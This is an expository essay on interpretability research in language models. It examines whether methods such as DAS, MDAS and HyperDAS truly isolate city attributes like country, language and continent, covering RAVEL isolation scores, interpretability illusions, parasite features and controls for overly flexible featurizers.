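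Cohen and colleagues listed by hand which types of fact depend on each other type. Their tests of *logical generalization* check that dependent facts change as logic requires, and their tests of *relation specificity* check that the subject's other facts stay the same. RAVEL has no list of dependent facts, so every attribute except the target has to stay the same. A swap that changes both "France" to "Japan" and "French" to "Japanese" would therefore do well on Cohen and colleagues' criteria and badly on RAVEL's Iso score.

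Whether a failure to separate country from continent is the method's fault depends on how the model works out the continent. If the model retrieves the continent directly from the city, a clean country feature can exist, and a method that changes "Europe" to "Asia" along with the country has failed to find it. If the model computes the continent from the country, the change is correct, and an otherwise perfect country feature would have an Iso of at most 80%, because one of the five other attributes would always change. The low score would then reflect how the model works, and the label that keeps the continent unchanged would be wrong.

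The two accounts also differ on the effect of swapping a continent feature. If the model computes continent from country, the swap should leave the country unchanged. If the model stores the two jointly, changing either should tend to change the other.

Swapping MDAS's country feature at layer 16 changed the country 65.6% of the time for unseen cities, but rarely gave the city the source's continent. For a European city, a swap can therefore often produce "Japan" as the country and "Europe" as the continent. This is evidence that the model's continent answers don't depend on the country feature at that layer. But the model may have computed the continent from the country in an earlier layer. It would then already represent both by layer 16, so changing the country there would not affect the continent.

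### Evidence from edited models

If models routinely inferred a city's language from its country, editing the country should usually change the language. Cohen and colleagues' results suggest that editing one fact often fails to change the facts that depend on it, though the results cover many kinds of fact besides cities. They tested three methods that alter a model's weights, counting only successful edits and questions that the model had answered correctly before the edit. Depending on the method, GPT-2 XL's accuracy was 27% to 39% on logical generalization and 34% to 39% on relation specificity.

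These failures are weak evidence that the model stores the facts independently. If it did, its answers about dependent facts should stay the same. Cohen and colleagues inspected 200 failures in each of three models after edits with ROME, a method that changes the weights of an MLP layer. The models gave their original answer in only 20.5–27% of these cases. In the rest, they declined to answer, gave a different wrong answer or produced unrelated text, so the edits had often caused damage.

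Stating the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", worked better than ROME. For well-known subjects in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, accuracy was 57% on logical generalization, compared with 22% for ROME, and 78% on relation specificity, compared with 21%. The model can evidently draw many of these inferences from a fact stated in the prompt, but it may not draw them when it recalls the facts about Paris.

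*Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) instead attributes ripple effects, its term for unwanted side effects, primarily to correlations in the model's latent space, the space of its internal representations. On this account, facts with related representations change together whether or not one follows from the other. This explanation fits latitude and longitude better than computation does, because neither coordinate can be worked out from the other.

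### What the rise across layers can mean

In Llama2-7B, Iso for MDAS's country feature rises from 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16. One possible explanation is that the model has only a general code for the city at layer 8 and separates it into individual facts later. Another is that the model computes some attributes from the country between these layers, so a swap at layer 8 would change those attributes too, but one at layer 16 would come too late to affect them.

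The average can't distinguish these accounts. If a swap at layer 8 always changed continent and language but never the other three attributes, Iso would be 0.6. If it always changed the time zone as well, Iso would be 0.4. A general city code that changed each answer half the time would give 0.5. Huang and colleagues' curve lies between the first two values and matches the third, so distinguishing the accounts would require a separate curve for each attribute. Latitude and longitude should be well preserved even at layer 8 if the model computes language and continent from country, but their scores should also start low if it has a general city code.

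Intervening on the same token at a later layer seems unlikely to separate the attributes. In Llama3-8B, MDAS and HyperDAS both had their best Disentangle scores for cities at around layer 15 of 32. After that layer, the model may already have copied the relevant information from the city's token to later tokens.

### Latitude and longitude in a second model

Any two of HyperDAS's subspaces in Llama3-8B, including those for latitude and longitude, share nearly all their dimensions. It is therefore more informative to compare the vectors that adjust the shared subspace for each attribute. The vectors for city attributes were all fairly similar by average cosine similarity, but those for latitude and longitude were especially close. If these two vectors were identical, swapping latitude and swapping longitude at the same tokens would be the same intervention.

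HyperDAS's high average Iso for cities could hide one entangled pair of this kind.

Latitude and longitude were therefore hard to separate in two models and with a method that chooses its own tokens. The models may store a city's rough location, for example its region, and derive both numbers from that. To cause this difficulty, they would have to encode location in some way other than along two straight axes, such as by giving each region its own direction. MDAS could rotate two straight axes into latitude and longitude, even if they were tilted.

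### Features in other places or other shapes

Huang and colleagues intervened only at the last token of the city's name, and they note that an attribute may be spread over several tokens or layers. HyperDAS, which can select other tokens, selected more than one 53% of the time. In deep layers it often intervened on punctuation in prompts that imitate data files, where nobody had known that the model stored attributes. Some of MDAS's failures may therefore come from intervening at only one fixed token.

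A rotation also can't separate attributes that the model encodes along curves. Suppose a two-dimensional vector encodes A in its length and B in its angle. The base is (3, 4), with length 5, and the source is (0, 10), with length 10. Changing only A should give (6, 8), which has the source's length and the base's angle. Swapping a single direction can change the length and keep the angle only if that direction points along the base. That swap gives (4.8, 6.4), which has length 8 instead of 10. A base with another angle would also need a different direction. Swapping both coordinates changes both attributes.

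Arad and colleagues describe a featurizer that adds a small non-linear network to DAS, so it could represent such curves. Its interchange accuracy on the three city attributes was between 70% and 83%. This success may mean that the model's features are partly non-linear.

If a non-linear map separates country from language where a rotation fails, its success may come from its extra flexibility. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that if the map can be arbitrarily complex, some alignment between a network and a proposed algorithm always exists. The paper also shows that researchers can learn such maps in practice, even for networks that can't do the task. So the map's success alone doesn't show that the model keeps country and language separate.

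### Training a model to make isolated swaps possible

*Superposition Without Interference?* changes the model so that swaps interfere less with each other. The researchers took a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 features for the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and continued its training on mathematics problems. They added a penalty to its reconstruction loss:

λ · Σ ⟨fⱼ, fₖ⟩², summed over pairs of different features

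Here fⱼ and fₖ are the directions that the autoencoder uses to write two features into the activation vector. The penalty is zero if all the feature directions are at right angles to each other. The researchers then froze these directions, placed the autoencoder inside the model so that all information passed through it, and fine-tuned the model around it.

The paper's theory explains why right angles should help. If a reader measures each feature by taking the dot product of its direction with the activation vector, increasing feature j by δ changes the measurement of feature k by δ·⟨fⱼ, fₖ⟩. With a δ of 200 and a cosine of 0.02, the change is 4. Interference can't disappear, because 65,536 directions can't all be at right angles to each other in 2,304 dimensions. Their root-mean-square cosine must be at least about 0.02.

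The main test used 12 features for men's first names and 30 word problems. Whenever the feature for one name was active, the researchers switched it off and added another name's feature at a strength of 200. All combinations gave 3,960 cases. The model used the new name in 74.9% of them with the strongest penalty and in 62.2% without a penalty. Its math accuracy did not differ significantly.

The evidence on side effects is weaker. The share of the original wording kept in order was 0.773 with the strongest penalty and 0.763 with no penalty, and the confidence intervals overlap. The two milder penalties scored lower than no penalty. In one example, the researchers replaced "Mike" with a feature for aquariums, and the model wrote about "Aquaman". Some information about a male character had evidently remained in the vector or in the surrounding text.

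The test also leaves out the hard case, where the model may use one attribute to work out another. It may use a city's country to work out the city's language, but a person's name has no effect on the answer to a word problem, as the researchers acknowledge. Because they altered the model, their result can't show how the original Gemma-2-2B or Llama2-7B organises its knowledge.

### Experiments that could tell the explanations apart

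Cities that are exceptions in their own country would be especially useful. Most people in Montreal speak French, but English is the most common language in Canada. A researcher could move Montreal's country feature into Tokyo, get the answer "Canada" to the country question, and then ask about Tokyo's language.

| How the model handles country and language | Expected answer |
|---|---|
| It stores them separately, and the feature holds only the country | Japanese |
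| It computes the language from the country | English |
| It stores them jointly | French |

The test requires a model that answers "French" for Montreal and "English" for Canada before any swap. Repeating the test at several layers could also show where the model infers the language. If the answer is "English" after a swap at layer 8 and "Japanese" after one at layer 16, the model probably infers the language between those layers. A similar test for continent could use Vladivostok, an Asian city in a country that a model may associate with Europe.

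An answer of "French" would be inconclusive, because a feature with surplus directions would also produce it. The researcher could retrain the feature on many more pairs in which country and language vary separately. If the answer changes to "Japanese" for new cities, country and language were too correlated in the original training pairs. If it stays "French", the researcher could try several tokens at once, and then non-linear maps. Training the same non-linear map on a network that hasn't learned the facts would show how much of any success comes from the map's flexibility.

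For latitude and longitude, one could ask the model which of two cities is further north or further west instead of asking for coordinates. If swapping the latitude feature changes the longitude number but not the answer about which city is further west, the entanglement probably arises where the model produces numbers. If the comparison changes too, the feature probably encodes the city's position as a whole.

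The method in *Bucketing the Good Apples* could reveal a more specific form of joint storage, in which a model encodes one attribute relative to another. The method links two inputs if swaps between them work in both directions, then searches for groups in which at least 98% of pairs are linked. In a logic task, the researchers tested a feature for the output of "(P and Q) or R" with an accuracy of about 78%. The inputs split into two groups according to whether "P and Q" was true, which showed that the high-level model needed a separate variable for that step. To apply the method to cities, one would link only pairs from different countries. If the groups then matched the continents, the model might encode each country relative to its continent, so that the same value means one country in Europe and another in Asia.

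## Whether a clean score shows a feature the model uses

Suppose a continent feature has Cause and Iso scores close to 100% on unseen cities. Those scores are enough for a developer who wants to change one fact without disturbing others, but a researcher who wants to explain why the model normally places Paris in Europe also needs evidence that the unaltered model uses this feature. A swap shows only how the model responds when someone changes the feature, and the model may respond to changes that no text would cause.

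### A direction that works only under intervention

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how DAS can find a direction that controls the answer although the model doesn't normally use it. They call this an *interpretability illusion*. It combines two directions:

- a *disconnected* direction, along which base and source differ but which no later layer reads
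- a *dormant* direction, which could change the answer but has the same value for base and source

Swapping either the disconnected direction or the dormant direction alone has no effect. Swapping a direction halfway between them does have an effect, because the difference along the disconnected direction then moves the vector along the dormant one.

In a two-dimensional example, one component of a model produces a vector (u, v). The first number, u, is −1 for European cities and 1 for Asian ones, but no later layer uses it. Later layers add 3v to the log odds of "Asia" over "Europe", but v is 0 for every city. Paris therefore has the vector (−1, 0) and Tokyo has (1, 0). The model gets its usual answer by another route, which gives Paris log odds of −2.

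| What the swap transfers | New vector | Log odds of "Asia" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| u alone | (1, 0) | −2 | Europe |
| v alone | (−1, 0) | −2 | Europe |
| Whole vector | (1, 0) | −2 | Europe |
| Diagonal, 45° | (0, 1) | 1 | Asia |

The difference between the cities is (2, 0), and its component along the diagonal is (1, 1). Adding this component to Paris's vector gives (0, 1), so v takes a value it never has for a real city. If v affects no other answer, the diagonal has perfect Cause and Iso scores, even though the model doesn't normally use the diagonal to answer the question.

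### The illusion in GPT-2 Small

Makelov and colleagues looked for this effect in GPT-2 Small, using sentences such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to". Wang and colleagues had already traced how the model arrives at "Mary". Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal the position of the repeated name, and heads in later layers use this signal to copy the other name. The MLP of layer 8 lies between the two groups of heads but seemed to contribute very little.

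Makelov and colleagues used DAS to learn one direction inside this MLP and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They then swapped each direction between sentences that differed only in the order of the first two names. The table shows how far the model's preference for the correct name fell, in log odds. A fall of 100% means the model favors neither name on average.

| What the swap transfers | Fall in preference | Answers changed |
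|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP vector | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The MLP direction moved the model almost halfway towards the wrong name, while swapping the entire MLP vector made the model slightly more confident in the right one. Removing the disconnected part of the direction eliminated most of its effect. Such parts are easy to find in an MLP. This one has 3,072 internal numbers but writes only 768 to the residual stream, so changes along at least 2,304 dimensions don't affect its output.

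Removing the disconnected part of the residual-stream direction made little difference. Every direction in the residual stream can be read by at least one later component, so the researchers counted a part as disconnected if none of three important attention heads could read it. They regard the residual-stream direction as a genuine success for DAS. It had a cosine of 0.78 with the direction to which those heads were most sensitive.

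The MLP direction changed only 4.2% of answers, so its Cause score would have shown that it was weak. The results on factual recall are more worrying because one-dimensional swaps in MLPs did change answers, for example from "Paris" to "Rome" for the location of the Eiffel Tower. The effect again disappeared without the disconnected part, and swapping the whole MLP vector hardly changed the preference between the two cities.

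New test data doesn't reveal the problem either. Makelov and colleagues tested the GPT-2 Small directions on sentences with new names, objects, places and templates. The illusion persisted because the disconnected direction also distinguished the two word orders in the new sentences.

### The reply, and what remains in dispute

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, responded with *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. According to *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), the reply's central objection is that a model's genuine encoding of a concept may lie partly along directions that later layers ignore, so using those directions doesn't make an intervention unfaithful.

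Suppose that, in the example above, an earlier layer writes the continent into both numbers, so that Paris is (−1, −1) and Tokyo is (1, 1), while later layers still read only v. The diagonal was an illusion in the original network, but here it is a faithful feature because the model itself encodes the continent along it, even though later layers ignore one of its two components. Swapping it gives Paris exactly Tokyo's vector.

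Makelov and colleagues' removal test gets this case right, because swapping v alone now changes the answer. The disagreement over what counts as dormant is harder to resolve. In the original example, the direction at right angles to the diagonal would move v by −1, which cancels the diagonal's effect. One could therefore say that the component contains either no continent features or two that normally cancel out, since both descriptions fit the numbers.

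A toy network in Makelov and colleagues' paper has this ambiguity. Its hidden vector is (x, 0, x) and its output is 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. Swapping the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 makes the output equal the source's x, apparently through the dormant h₂. But they acknowledge in a footnote that the labels are artificial, because rotating the hidden vector can make this direction the faithful one. Their removal test also fails to mark it as an illusion, because swapping only (0, 2, 1), the one direction that affects the output, has the full effect.

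They reply that in real models, such a rotation would have to mix the activations of different components, like an MLP and the residual stream. This reply is persuasive only if the boundaries between components matter to the explanation. Causal abstraction doesn't settle whether they do, since it requires effects to match under intervention, regardless of what the feature normally does.

Makelov and colleagues' strongest evidence against cancelling features comes from replacing the MLP's weights with random ones. They still found a direction inside the MLP, and its effect was even stronger than the original's. Training can't have built a pair of cancelling features into random weights. One can still call them features, but they are then no evidence of what the model learned.

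The two camps overlap, since Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the 2024 conference version of the paper on the illusion.

### Which checks expose the illusion

An isolation test detects an illusory direction only if the direction's dormant part also affects another listed attribute. MDAS's training would favour dormant directions that have no such effect, so a high Iso score does not rule out an illusory direction.

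Swapping the whole vector at the same place is a better check. If that has no effect but swapping only a direction within the vector does, swapping the direction probably activates a pathway that is normally inactive. A second check is to remove the part of the direction that later layers can't read, which is simplest in an MLP.

RAVEL's swaps are in the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues consider the illusion less likely because no earlier component can bypass a swap at the same token. The whole-vector check is also less informative there, because the vector at "Paris" carries the continent and swapping it changes the answer whether or not a learned direction is faithful.

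A direction can also be partly illusory. In an example from Tanyel and Ayvaz, base and source differ by (1, 0), and the output changes by the sum of the changes in the two coordinates. Swapping the whole vector changes the output by 1. Swapping a direction at 22.5° changes it by 1.207, because this also moves the second coordinate by 0.354, even though the two inputs are equal there. Cause counts both swaps as successes if both change the answer, so detecting the difference requires comparing the log odds.

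Tanyel and Ayvaz made this comparison in six small models. DAS trained with cross-entropy had a larger effect than the whole vector at most of the places they tested, including some where the whole vector had no significant effect. By this standard, even the successful residual direction in GPT-2 Small is not entirely clean, since its effect was larger than the whole vector's (140.7% compared with 123.6%).

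### Vectors that no text produces

In the two-dimensional illusion, the swap created the vector (0, 1), which no city has. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) study the wider problem of interventions that create representations the model doesn't normally produce, in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*. According to Sutter and colleagues' description of that work, some of these representations are harmless because they diverge in directions that later layers ignore, while others are *pernicious* because they activate pathways that are inactive in the model's normal computation.

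A swap that isolates an attribute inevitably creates a vector somewhat different from those that real inputs produce. For example, a vector that places Paris in Asia but keeps it in France has to be new, even though each part comes from a real input. An unusual swapped vector is therefore not enough reason to reject a feature.

Isolation tests detect divergence when it damages other answers, although such damage doesn't show that the feature carries other attributes. They miss a hidden pathway that changes only the target. To find such a pathway, a researcher can compare the swapped vectors with ordinary ones along the directions that most affect the answer. Makelov and colleagues did this for GPT-2 Small. Before the swap, the MLP's output along such a direction differed only slightly between the two word orders. After the swap, it differed strongly and with the opposite sign.

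### Reading one attribute and writing another

A swap can produce an ordinary vector and still support a false explanation. Sutter and colleagues call the features behind such swaps *parasite features*. A parasite feature reads one attribute from the source and writes to a direction that controls a different attribute in the base. Unlike in Makelov and colleagues' illusion, the model may normally use both directions, but not together.

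Suppose a vector encodes the gender of a noun in u and its number in v, and the model chooses between "is" and "are" from the sign of v:

- man (−1, −1)
- woman (1, −1)
- men (−1, 1)
- women (1, 1)

Suppose we hypothesize, falsely, that the subject's gender determines whether the verb is singular or plural. Instead of rotating the vector, we rewrite it with the coordinates u and v − u. We then swap u from "woman" into "man" and keep the base's v − u, which is 0. Converting back gives (1, 1), which is the vector for "women", so the model answers "are" and a check for unusual vectors would find nothing wrong.

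In general, a swap of one coordinate under an invertible linear map has the form

h_new = h_base + [r·(h_source − h_base)]·w

where r is the direction from which the swap reads and w is the direction in which it writes. The map requires r·w = 1. Here r is (1, 0) and w is (1, 1). A rotation is more restrictive because r and w must be the same. With these four vectors, the best any single rotated direction can do is to move v for "man" from −1 to 0, the boundary between singular and plural.

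That restriction helps but gives no guarantee. If gender were encoded as −3 and 3, swapping the diagonal would move v from −1 to 2. Sutter and colleagues prove that rotations can find parasite features if the inputs are far enough apart along the direction being read, relative to their range along the direction that controls the output. The conditions are looser for invertible linear maps.

### Parasite features in trained models

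The experiments in *Parasite Features* used a map only slightly more flexible than DAS's rotation. This map rotates the vector, applies a linear map to two of the new coordinates, and swaps the first. Sutter and colleagues tested the gender hypothesis in Pythia-1B with 400 training pairs and 50 test pairs, all with singular subjects. The method found features that made gender control the verb's number, and it worked better than a rotation alone.

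The comparison varied in two other models. At the best layer of Qwen2-1.5B, the extra linear map raised the odds of the intended verb form about 17-fold, and a rotation raised them about eightfold. In GPT-2 Medium, each raised them about 12-fold. Plain DAS can evidently produce a sizeable effect for a rule that English doesn't have.

A second experiment tested the carry in two-digit addition, which changes the sum by ten. Mueller and colleagues had found no successful rotation for it in Llama-3.1-8B. Sutter and colleagues trained their map on 34,400 pairs and tested it on 1,000. At layer 20, the map succeeded at least 96.6% of the time.

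They then trained the map to use the carry to change the sum by a number from 1 to 9. It succeeded at least 96.6% of the time for each number. A carry in ordinary addition can't change a sum by seven, so the method's success with ten is poor evidence that it found the model's carry.

Two further checks support this. The researchers moved inputs to many points in the learned plane, recorded the outputs, and found that the direction separating carry from no carry was at right angles to the one that changed the sum. By contrast, in a control experiment on ordinary subject–verb agreement, singular and plural inputs already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs.

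They also removed the plane from the vector. Accuracy on addition was 98.8%, compared with 99.1% for the unaltered model and 99.12% (± 0.13) after removing random planes. The plane is hardly necessary for addition, although other components might compensate for its loss. None of this rules out that the model represents a genuine carry in some other form, as Sutter and colleagues acknowledge.

A third experiment used sentences such as "The breakfast was impressive and rewarding". The researchers trained a map to make entertainment words produce "positive" and food words produce "negative", regardless of the adjectives. On new words, the swap made the intended label about 37 times more probable relative to the other label.

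### Would isolation catch a parasite?

Because r·w = 1, the swap always gives the base the source's value along the direction it reads. In the gender example, this makes "man" feminine as well as plural. If the model also uses this direction to choose pronouns, a prompt that should continue with "he" will reveal the change.

A parasitic continent feature might similarly read the country and write to the continent. Testing the country would expose it if later layers still read the country from the same direction. If they don't, or if nobody tests the attribute that the feature reads, the Iso score can still be perfect. This is a practical concern, because the parasitic feature in the carry experiment passed even though the score required the whole sum to be correct, including an unchanged ones digit.

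The most useful extra check is to train the same method on a hypothesis that can't be true. For RAVEL, one could randomly assign each country one of the six continents and train a feature to move those labels between cities. If that feature also scores well on new cities, the score for the real continents shows little about how the model represents them. Removing the proposed feature and mapping where ordinary inputs lie can then help explain a good score.

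### When the featurizer can fit anything

More flexible maps make the problem worse. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves that an arbitrarily complex map can align a network with almost any algorithm. Suppose there are a few cities, each with a different activation vector. A sufficiently complex map can assign each vector any coordinates we like. It can give Paris the continent coordinate "Europe" and a second coordinate that identifies the city. Swapping in "Asia" creates a new pair of coordinates, which the inverse map can convert into any unused vector, including one that makes the model answer "Asia" for the continent and "French" for the language. The swap then succeeds if such a vector exists, whether or not the model represents continents separately.

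Isolation therefore can't solve this problem, because a flexible map can learn to produce the additional answers that isolation requires. Testing on new cities rules out a simple lookup table, but not a map that has learned the task. Tanyel and Ayvaz note that the 2025 paper found that even linear maps sometimes had higher interchange accuracy than the network had on the task, and that it suggested the map may "learn the task".

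Allowing only rotations would avoid this but miss any non-linear features. A researcher can instead report results for several kinds of map and run each on a network with random weights as a control. The false-hypothesis test is still necessary, because a parasite feature may depend on directions that only a trained model has.

### Groups of inputs hidden by an average

A feature can also be genuine for some inputs and wrong for others. *Bucketing the Good Apples* looks for these groups of inputs. It links two inputs when swaps between them work in both directions, then searches outward from each of the ten inputs with the most links. A classifier then learns to predict which group a new input belongs to.

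The clearest result comes from a task in which Gemma-2-2B-Instruct reads ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and then answers a question such as "Who filled a cup?" The researchers hypothesized that the model finds the position of the relevant statement and retrieves the name from it. They swapped whole layer-15 vectors at the last token of 512 prompts, and only 24% of pairs were linked.

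The hypothesis worked well when the answer was in one of the first three statements or the last, but badly when it was in one of the six in between. When a simple rule based on position selected new prompts for the successful group, 90% of swaps within the group worked. When a classifier using SAE features selected them, 98% did. Testing on new prompts matters because the search looks for groups in which swaps work, and it could find small groups by chance.

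The MDAS language feature in Llama-3.1-8B is a less convincing case, because an empty feature could have produced the same groups of English- and Spanish-speaking cities. The researchers trained the language feature at layer 14 and sampled five pairs about language for every pair about another attribute, but its accuracy remained low.

A classifier predicted the groups for new cities with 90% accuracy. This doesn't show that the MDAS feature distinguishes languages, because the classifier used SAE features of the whole activation vector, which contains much more than the swapped subspace. Its most important features were also only loosely related to those languages.

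Isolation scores can hide similar groups of cities. Suppose swapping a continent feature preserves the language for 95% of base cities but changes it for the other 5%, which are all the Swiss and Belgian cities. Iso would still look excellent. One could apply the same grouping method to isolation by linking two cities if swapping the continent feature in either direction leaves both languages unchanged. Only pairs with different languages should count.

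RAVEL's 800 cities form 639,200 ordered pairs, so testing every pair for six features with six questions each would require about 23 million swaps. A random sample of pairs, broken down by country and language, would reveal large groups of failures with far fewer swaps.
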